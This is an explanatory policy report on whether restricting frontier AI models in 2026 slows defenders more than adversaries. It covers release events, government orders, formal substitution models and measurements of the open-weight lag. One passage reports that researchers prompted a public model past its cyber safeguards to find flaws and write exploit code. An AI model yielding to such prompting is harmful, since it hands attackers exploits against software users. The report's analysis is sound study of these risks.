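# Does Restricting Frontier AI Slow Progress and Create Gaps That Add Risk?

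## What the claim says and what is being restricted

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. Most people use these models through a chat service or a paid interface for programmers, and for some years developers normally sold new ones to anyone who wanted them. This became less common in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the American companies with the strongest public models, each limited a new model, or some of its capabilities, to a short list of users. In June the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

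The main worry was computer security. Recent models can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, which helps people who repair software as well as people who break into it. Biology poses the same problem, since a model that helps design a gene therapy might also help design a dangerous virus.

Restricted release means making a finished model available only to chosen users, in stages, or with some uses blocked. Its critics say it defeats its own purpose because the people who would make AI and the world safer have to wait while rivals, attackers and the developers themselves move ahead. This argument consists of five claims, each of which depends on the one before.

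### The five links

1. Restriction delays useful work, such as repairing software, medical research or research on AI safety.
2. It delays sophisticated adversaries less.
3. It therefore opens capability gaps, in which one actor has better AI than another.
4. It opens control gaps, in which some actors run comparable AI with weaker safeguards.
5. These gaps add more risk than the restriction removes.

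A substitute is another model, however obtained, that is good enough for the task the restricted model would have served. The substitution rate is the expected number of substitutes that an actor shut out of a model obtains per year, so a steady rate of four means an average wait of three months. A sophisticated adversary is a state, criminal group or rival with the means to steal, copy, buy or build a substitute. An opportunistic misuser has few resources and does harm only if a capable model is easy to get. Restriction might stop opportunistic misusers almost completely but barely slow a foreign intelligence service.

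A capability gap is the difference in capability between the best AI available to one actor and the best available to another. The internal-public gap is the capability gap between the models a developer uses itself and those the public can use. A control gap is the difference in safeguards, monitoring and oversight applied to comparable models held by different actors.

Each step in the claim can be true while the next is false. If a developer keeps to itself a model that no other model comes close to, a hospital's security team loses months of useful work, but an adversary's intelligence service waits just as long and gains no lead. If the service does get the model early, the hospital may still find the same flaws with an older model, in which case the service has better AI but no advantage at the task. A real capability gap need not create a control gap, because a developer whose engineers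 use a stronger model than the public's may monitor that model more closely than any other. A control gap may also do little harm. If blocked users switch to an unguarded model that is too weak to be dangerous, while the restriction keeps a dangerous model from many opportunistic misusers, overall risk falls.

The last link is the hardest to establish because it compares two quantities, and much of the public argument covers only their direction, not their size. A chain like this is also easy to overrate when it is told as a story. If each link has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance that all five hold is about 33%. Still, a broken link does not show that restriction is justified. Late access for defenders could raise risk even without a control gap, and someone who rejects every link after the first may reasonably think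 the lost medical research outweighs the benefits of restriction.

### What a restriction acts on

A restriction can limit outside access to a finished model, the developer's own use of it, or the training of the next one. Nearly all the disputes of 2026 were about outside access.

Limits on internal use are rarer. One came about almost by accident. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) makes clear that the government's June order covered foreign nationals employed by the company, as well as its customers. Limits can also apply to training. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training after a security incident, during its own testing, that involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The pause lasted while OpenAI strengthened isolation, monitoring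 and alignment controls. A milder measure is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put forward proposals for pacing.

The three kinds of limit affect the gaps differently. The internal-public gap widens if a developer closes outside access while its engineers carry on as before, but narrows if it limits what those engineers may do with the model. A training pause doesn't affect existing models, but it delays that developer's next one and lets any rival who keeps training gain ground. So evidence that security firms lost three weeks' work without a model is of very little use for judging pacing.

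Developers can limit outside access in several ways. The simplest is to choose the users. A vetted access programme gives approved users a model with fewer blocked uses. A defender-first window is the period when selected defenders have a model before its wide release. In a staged release, everyone is meant to get the model eventually, but at different times, and each stage gives the developer a chance to see what goes wrong.

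Blocking topics restricts access based on the content of each request. A safeguard classifier is a program that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's Fable 5, for instance, sends flagged requests to a weaker model if they concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

Rules on nationality are newer, and they depend on information that online services seldom have about their users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the June order as an escalation in the use of export controls. It advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

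A developer can also withhold the model's weights, the learned parameters that make it work. Anyone can download, run and modify open weights, and nobody can take them back once they are released. The leading American companies withhold the weights of their strongest models so routinely that people rarely count this as a restriction. But the other forms of restriction depend on it, because a developer can't enforce a list of approved users on a model that anyone can download, and whoever runs the model can leave out the classifiers.

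### From GPT-2 to Gemini 4

Staged release is older than the present dispute. In 2019 OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in successive versions and shared it with selected partners. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, expected the technology to mature within a year or two and thought it could then be used for disinformation or propaganda. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats this episode as the precedent for 2026 and quotes OpenAI's aim of giving "people time to assess the properties of these models". RUSI sees the events of 2026 as consolidating an existing practice rather than breaking sharply with it.

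On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company therefore gave it to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic hoped to give ordinary users access to models of this class once it had safeguards that could catch the most dangerous outputs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that by early June the project had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries.

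At about the same time, an executive order of 2 June told federal agencies to set up a framework for early government access to powerful new models. Fortune (2026) reports that companies could voluntarily provide this access for up to 30 days before broader release. The threshold for which models the order covers is classified, which RUSI criticises because outsiders cannot see the criteria.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released the same model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with its strictest classifiers, and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

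Both models were available for three days. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to them by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

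The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this exposed anything special. In the company's tests, several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Anthropic says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, so there is little public evidence from the other side to compare with its tests.

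On 25 June, while Fable 5 was offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's offices for cybersecurity and for science policy had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day with a limited preview for about 20 companies.

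Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo reported by Quartz (2026) that the government was approving access customer by customer, which goes well beyond being kept informed. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. Legally it presumably was, but the order to Anthropic two weeks earlier would have given a company good reason to agree.

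Anthropic's models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after its withdrawal, with an extra classifier trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. By mid-July GPT-5.6 Sol was competing for the same customers. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) says this competition made Anthropic abandon a plan to drop Fable 5 from its subscriptions. Anthropic had made that plan because it was short of computing capacity, so some of the limits users met that summer were unrelated to safety.

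The autumn's restrictions were narrower. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The company promised a broad release soon but reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. On the same day Anthropic released two upgraded models, Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

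A day later, Google followed with the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners limited access to its cyber defence tools (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). On 30 September, Google temporarily withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public (Digital Journal, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). It first gave the model, without its cyber guardrails, to defenders chosen through Fairwind (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google made the model generally available on 13 October.

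The public waited nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview for a model of the same class, perhaps two or three weeks for GPT-5.6, and thirteen days for Argon. All three waits start at the announcement, and each model had existed inside its company for some time before that.

### Who may use what in December 2026

As of early December, all three companies give ordinary customers at least some access to models at this level of capability. Their restrictions mainly cover advanced cybersecurity and, at Anthropic, biology. Anthropic's latest release was on 9 November, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two sets of permissions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists who can use the public version and where its flagged requests go. OpenAI has made Astra public since its September announcement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu,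 2026) announces access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers.

| Developer | Open to the public | For vetted users only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2, with many cybersecurity and biology requests rerouted to weaker Claude models | Mythos 5.2, by application, for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Astra, with safeguards that can slow, pause or stop a flagged task | Astra's most advanced cyber functions | Fried |
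| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Argon without cyber guardrails, through Fairwind | Kavukcuoglu; Kovacs |

"Public" access can require payment. Argon in Google's chat app is for subscribers to either of two paid plans, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026), and Fable 5.2 comes with Anthropic's paid plans or at a price per use. The vetted programmes have become larger and more formal. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three tiers of access. A week later, Google began extending Fairwind to hundreds of additional partners, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). New models may still go to defenders first. The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Google did this again with another model in late October, but the article is a weak source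 because AI-assisted staff wrote it.

### Who argues what

The complaint about delay comes partly from the developers. OpenAI wrote in June that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from those who need them, including cyber defenders.

Others are more worried about rivals. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that restricting the best American models departs "at our peril" from a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. In the same article, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that competition between laboratories, which constantly overtake one another, has driven AI's rapid progress, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, thought the government's course would crash the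 American AI market.

Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues more broadly that restriction gains only a little time, because open models will soon reach the same capabilities. It also argues that, in the meantime, restriction concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and draws money away from repairing vulnerable systems. It accepts, however, that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. RUSI also sees reasonable arguments for graded access, but fears that ad hoc control by companies and one government will push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models and leave each developer to bargain alone with Washington.

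On the other side, Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the April restriction the day Anthropic announced it. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the AI subscription company Every, told Axios that government involvement was "super important" as long as officials balance safety against broad access. The investor Mark Pincus mainly asked for clear rules, because it is hard to build a business when they keep changing.

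Anthropic fits neither camp. It restricts its own models and believes that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". It said the June order did not meet that standard. OpenAI's position is also mixed. In June it objected to officials controlling access, but in September it restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber functions itself. Fried reports that OpenAI conceded this would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their defences.

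## Whom a restriction delays: a model of the trade-off

The second step in the critics' argument is that restriction delays sophisticated adversaries less than it delays people doing useful work. Whether this is true depends on what each group could use instead, so studying the restricted model alone can't settle it. Anthropic made this kind of argument in its reply to the June order, saying that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

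Security researchers were already arguing about this problem twenty years ago, but in the case of software flaws rather than models that find them.

### The older debate about software flaws

Someone who discovers a flaw in a widely used program can report it to the maker or keep quiet. A report normally leads to a patch, which protects the users who install it. But the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users install it months late. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reduced the choice to an inequality. Publication has a known cost, namely the attacks on users who haven't yet patched. Silence costs nothing if no attacker ever finds the flaw. If an attacker does find it, silence costs more than publication, because a period of secret attacks comes first and the public attacks follow anyway. With p as the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw,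 publication lowers the expected cost only if

p × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks.

If the secret attacks would do a fifth as much damage as the public ones, p must be above 83%. Rescorla found no clear evidence that any product was running out of flaws. With so many left, an attacker would seldom find the same one, so Rescorla saw no reason to believe that publication reduced the total damage from intrusions.

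Ozment (2005) answered in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* with rough evidence from Microsoft products that different people often found the same flaw within a fairly short time. If so, long secrecy is dangerous, which supports giving software makers a deadline. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled how a public body should set one in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. They found that makers typically patch later than is best for society, so the body should shorten the period of secrecy to hurry them. Canann (2019) added in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply.

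OpenAI borrowed the vocabulary of this debate when it called the staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, then asked how well the lessons carry over to AI. They call it counterfactual possession when an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway. They expect publication to most help people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. However, they doubt that publishing AI research would favour defenders as often as publishing software flaws does. A software maker can often write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically, but when criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. This objection is weaker for Mythos, since the main worry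 there is ordinary software flaws, which people can patch.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the comparison with substitutes into a general rule. They ask for an open model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology. An analyst has to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what the new model adds, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties. Six of the seven misuse studies they checked left out part of this analysis. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Critics of restriction fear that this is no longer true for defenders to whom developers don't give access. Kapoor and colleagues also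 concede that their framework ignores the downsides of not releasing a model.

### Commey's model

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restriction without monitored alternatives moves risk elsewhere, as users turn to informal channels and foreign providers. The paper does not compare what different groups gain or lose. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) makes that comparison in a formal model.

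A laboratory has finished a model that people can use for harm or for protection. The laboratory's decision about release affects sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic misusers and many scattered defenders, including independent maintainers and organisations.

The laboratory can keep the model behind controlled access, or give it to selected defenders and release it to everyone after a set period. It can also publish the weights at once, with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions. Commey's "controlled access" category covers both a hosted model with classifiers, which is what most customers use today, and a model available only to a list of fifty partners. The policy rankings below are therefore about open weights, while the results on waiting times apply to any release that gives both groups full use of the model.

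Under controlled access, each group waits a random time for a substitute. Commey assumes that a group without one has the same chance of getting one in the next week however long it has waited, so the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. If the substitution rate is s per year, the probability of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−st), where e is about 2.718. The rates of separate routes add up, so if theft had a rate of 0.20, distillation 0.30 and rival releases 0.45, the total would be 0.95.

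Commey assumes baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months for a substitute. Commey calls these rates illustrative and lists both groups' real waiting times among the quantities that nobody has measured. Even at these rates, adversaries get a substitute first only 58% of the time.

#### Time with the capability

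Commey's first result compares how much time each group has with the capability, discounting later access at a rate r of 0.35 a year. A group that has the model from the start gets 1/r years of discounted access, and a group that waits T years gets exp(−rT)/r. If adversaries' wait is exponentially distributed with substitution rate s, the average of exp(−rT) is s/(s + r), so restriction leaves them that fraction of the discounted access they would have had under immediate release. For defenders, whose substitution rate is d, the fraction is d/(d + r).

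Both fractions rise with the rate, so restriction gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when s is greater than d. At the baseline rates, adversaries keep 73% of their discounted access under restriction and defenders keep 67%.

#### Capability on a given date

A policymaker may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. By time t, a restricted group has found a substitute with probability 1 − exp(−st). Immediate release makes access certain, so it raises the probability of access by exp(−st). If the model adds q units to the group's capability, release raises the group's expected capability at time t by q × exp(−st).

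The table shows the result after one year when the model is worth one unit to everyone.

| Group | Substitution rate per year | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | close to 0 | close to 0% | almost 1 |

Release adds more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries because fewer defenders would have found a substitute anyway. But the difference is small, peaking at 0.11 after about 15 months and then shrinking as both groups catch up.

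The result also depends on the model being equally useful to both groups. In Commey's baseline, the model is worth 1.10 units to an adversary and 0.95 to a defender, before counting what defenders gain from working in large numbers. With those values, release adds more to adversaries than to defenders at any point in the first seven months, and more to defenders after that. Different rates of finding substitutes can also reverse the result. If defenders found them at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at only 0.2, release would add 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders after a year.

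### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window protects people only after the selected defenders have fixed the flaws and users have installed the fixes. Let m be the rate at which this work is completed, so it takes 1/m years on average, and let w be the length of the window in years. The window succeeds if the work is finished before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

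The probability that the defenders finish in a brief interval dt at time t is m × exp(−mt) × dt. The probability that the adversaries still have nothing at that moment is exp(−st). Multiplying the two, and adding up the products from the start of the window to its end, gives

m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)w)).

The first factor is the chance that the defenders would win the race if there were no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

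Suppose deployment takes six months on average (m = 2), adversaries have Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, and the window lasts half a year. The chance of success is then about 52%, or 60% with Commey's own deployment rate of 2.5. With m = 2, a full-year window would raise the chance to 64%, and an endless one would raise it to only 68%. Doubling the speed of deployment within the original half-year window would raise it to 74%, so money for patching may do more good than a longer embargo.

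The windows of 2026 were much shorter. With m = 2, the formula gives a 27% chance for the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, and 7% for Argon's thirteen days. The real chances may well have been better, because the public versions came with cyber safeguards that vetted defenders could avoid, so some of the head start lasted beyond release. The formula also treats protection as one job that is either finished or not, whereas partners fix flaws one at a time, as Mozilla did with 271 in Firefox.

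*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) makes a stronger case for such windows. Whoever discovers a software flaw normally gives the maker 90 days to patch it before publishing it. The paper argues that AI undermines this arrangement, because attackers can now find the same flaw cheaply and can turn a published patch into an exploit within hours. It therefore proposes giving defenders early access to the AI model itself.

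Their reasoning depends on how many steps each side must take. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine more weeks to install it. For a single flaw, their estimates for Mythos Preview imply about seven weeks to a working exploit and ten to a shipped patch, so the attacker finishes first if both sides get the model at once. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only the previous model, Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks and the patch ships first.

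For Mythos, they calculate a best window of about 168 days, which would reduce the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. When they randomly varied their estimates for four successive pairs of models, a defender-first window was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the trials. The best length is less certain than the ranking of policies, because they got their capability estimates by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts and picked a cost of delay from the range in which a window of intermediate length is best.

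Their attacker also cannot obtain a substitute before the window ends. At Commey's baseline rate, an adversary would have a 35% chance of finding one within 168 days. But Commey leaves out what attackers learn from the defenders' work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, points out that attackers see every vulnerability the partners publish.

### When broad release beats control

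Even if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, releasing the model may be the wrong choice, because it gives those adversaries the model sooner and also gives it to opportunistic misusers who would otherwise never have had it.

Commey derives a threshold for a simple case in which harm grows in proportion to capability. Let H be the discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. Let G be the net value of everything else that release changes: better defence and wider benefits, minus casual misuse and irreversible losses. Control prevents a fraction r/(s + r) of H, so release is better if G is larger than the harm prevented. The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less harm control prevents, and release becomes the better policy once their substitution rate passes

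r × (H/G − 1).

If G is a quarter of H, the threshold is 1.05 a year, so control is slightly better at the baseline rate of 0.95. If G is half of H, the threshold drops to 0.35 and release is clearly better at that baseline rate. If G is zero or negative, there is no threshold, and control is better however quickly adversaries would find a substitute. If G is larger than H, release is better even if they would never find one.

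Opportunistic misuse can easily make G negative. In the one-year example, release gives defenders only 0.11 units of capability more than it gives sophisticated adversaries, but it gives opportunistic misusers almost a full unit. Suppose a unit prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when sophisticated adversaries have it. Counting only these three effects, release then does net harm if a unit causes more than about a ninth as much harm when opportunistic misusers have it. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly warned against judging publication only by the most capable wrongdoers, who are the hardest to hold back.

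The other large drawback of open release is that nobody can recall the weights. Commey counts this as a one-time loss for both kinds of open release and, in the baseline, sets the corresponding loss for controlled access to zero. Other runs of the model include a loss for controlled access, because controlled systems can also fail badly, for example if someone breaks into the provider or a government takes control of access.

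The case for release is much stronger if a hostile state already has a substitute. A restriction then takes tools from defenders without changing what the state can do. Only preventing casual misuse and irreversible losses could still justify the restriction.

Commey compares all four policies using a version of the model in which large capability gaps do disproportionate harm. The table gives each policy's welfare at the baseline, in arbitrary units where higher is better. The last column shows how often each policy was best across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

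| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Best policy in |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% of combinations |
| Defender-first window, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the model's baseline, the best policy is a restriction lasting 1.72 years, even though adversaries are faster than defenders. Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. The restriction is also only slightly better than safeguarded weights. Although Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove them, the safeguards still deter 62% of casual misuse in the baseline, while reducing defenders' gains by 13%.

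The percentages in the last column are shares of cases within the ranges Commey chose, not probabilities. They are more useful for showing which inputs matter. The share of cases in which controlled access is best falls from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for adversary substitution. It rises from 2.5% to 38.2% between the lowest and highest quarters for casual misuse, and falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed everyday benefits of release increase. An argument based only on how fast adversaries find substitutes therefore leaves out at least two inputs that matter more.

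The results also depend on the ranges chosen. When Commey widened them all, controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases, almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4%. Controlled access doesn't bring more everyday benefit than release in any of these runs, which tilts the comparison towards openness.

Even if the options could be ranked reliably for society, a laboratory might rank them differently. Commey notes that a laboratory may restrict access too much because it earns subscription revenue from controlled access even if the restriction adds no security. It may also release too freely if the harm from misuse falls on others. Landolt and colleagues worry that a laboratory will end a useful delay too early because it bears the burden of the delay itself.

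### How far the assumptions hold

Commey treats adversaries' and defenders' waiting times as independent, but both groups can get a substitute on the same day when a rival publishes open weights. The two results on access still hold, because each formula uses only one group's waiting time. But adversaries will less often have the capability while defenders lack it. With independent waits, the chance of this after one year is 30%. If 0.60 of each group's yearly rate came from releases that reach both at once, the chance would be 15%. Restriction would then do less damage than the full model indicates.

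Constant rates are also doubtful, since rivals tend to catch up after a fairly predictable delay. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind comparable closed ones on cyber tasks. Commey cites this figure but does not turn it into a substitution rate, because an actor may not be able to use a model on the day it comes out. If a substitute always took a year to arrive, no adversary would have one during a half-year window, and with m = 2 the window's chance of success would rise from 52% to 63%. For defenders, the assumption overstates the chance of success, because an exponential wait lets some of them finish almost at once. If testing and installing patches takes at least three months, any shorter window fails, and Argon's thirteen days would have had no chance rather than 7%.

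Access is also rarely all or nothing. A weaker model may be good enough for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided, so each task has its own substitution rate. Even a group that has the weights may lack the hardware to run them. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips, which a small hospital will not have. Commey tested such delays by adding a lag for each group between the release of weights and their use. With these lags added to the baseline, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders put the weights to use faster than sophisticated adversaries did.

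A harder problem is whether to count rival releases at all. Commey includes them in the substitution rate, so a laboratory that expects its rivals to release has less reason to hold back. But its own release then raises the rate for every other laboratory, and each can cite the others to justify releasing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set aside the argument that someone else will publish anyway and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. In the earlier illustration, removing the 0.45 for rival releases lowers the adversaries' rate to 0.50, and control then prevents 41% of their harm instead of 27%. The lower rate suits a government or a group of laboratories that can bind the main rivals, but a single company that cannot influence what Chinese developers publish has good reason to use the higher one.

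## How fast rivals and open models catch up

A rival's release is easier to put a date on than any other way an adversary can get a substitute. Every new model has a release date and test scores, so anyone can work out how long open-weight developers took to match a closed model's earlier score. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so the same calculation gives a rough lag between China and the United States. Estimates of that lag differ widely. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it.

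### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure how far an open model lags is to find the first closed model that scored as high and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai published on 16 June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of AI ability, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Z.ai might need much more than 3.4 months to match the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. The difference between the measured lag and the time needed to catch up matters when closed models' ability jumps, as it did in April with Mythos Preview.

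The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one capabilities index, publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, and collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who took different exams. The method uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports separate results for general and cyber ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers only cybersecurity, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

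| Source | What the tests covered | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | Average of leading models | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Average since January | 4 |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
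| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

One reason for the spread is that developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. CAISI's scores show a similar pattern. On a public set of graduate science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the two models scored 42% and 80%. Tuning may not explain all of the wider gap on the private test, because the science test is now so easy for leading models that it barely separates them.

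The lag is also longer on long tasks. On AISI's short tasks, which each test one skill, such as reverse engineering a program, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has few such networks to test on. However, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security-testing company Irregular, found the same weakness. The model handled difficult single exploits but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios, often getting through the first stage and then losing its way.

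Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has long objected to giving the gap as a single number, which he argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) hides which abilities the open models lack. In July, in *Open models recap*, he suggested that open models might be only a couple of months behind in programming, and that closed models are worth their price for a long tail of rarer tasks. His co-host, Florian Brand, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 at the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for everyday programming, which makes it three or four months behind. They also pointed out that outsiders might need an extra month to adapt a model as large as Kimi K3 and run it at scale, which release dates don't capture.

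It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. The cyber lag measured by AISI was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed, while the general lag measured by Epoch AI has grown slightly. There is no comparable estimate for biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it recorded how often and how fully the model answered, not whether the answers were right.

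### The June report that China had caught up

In late June, during the dispute over access to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, Axios reported that two security evaluations showed Chinese systems had "already caught up to the best U.S. models on cybersecurity". SecureWorld's *Alert* concluded that if a model anyone could download was performing at that level, restricting access to Mythos had probably not slowed adversaries much.

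Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, each evaluated GLM-5.2.

*We have Mythos at Home* (Semgrep, 2026) tested how well models find one kind of flaw, in which a web application shows one customer's record to another customer who changes the number in the request. Despite the title, it didn't test Mythos. On a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Anthropic's coding tool scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer versions of Opus, and GPT-5.5 scored 20%. It would be odd if newer versions of Opus were worse at this, so the test may be noisy. The software around the model mattered more than the model, since GPT-5.5 rose to 61% inside Semgrep's own system, which directs it to the relevant code. Semgrep warned that these results came from "one task, one dataset,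 one run".

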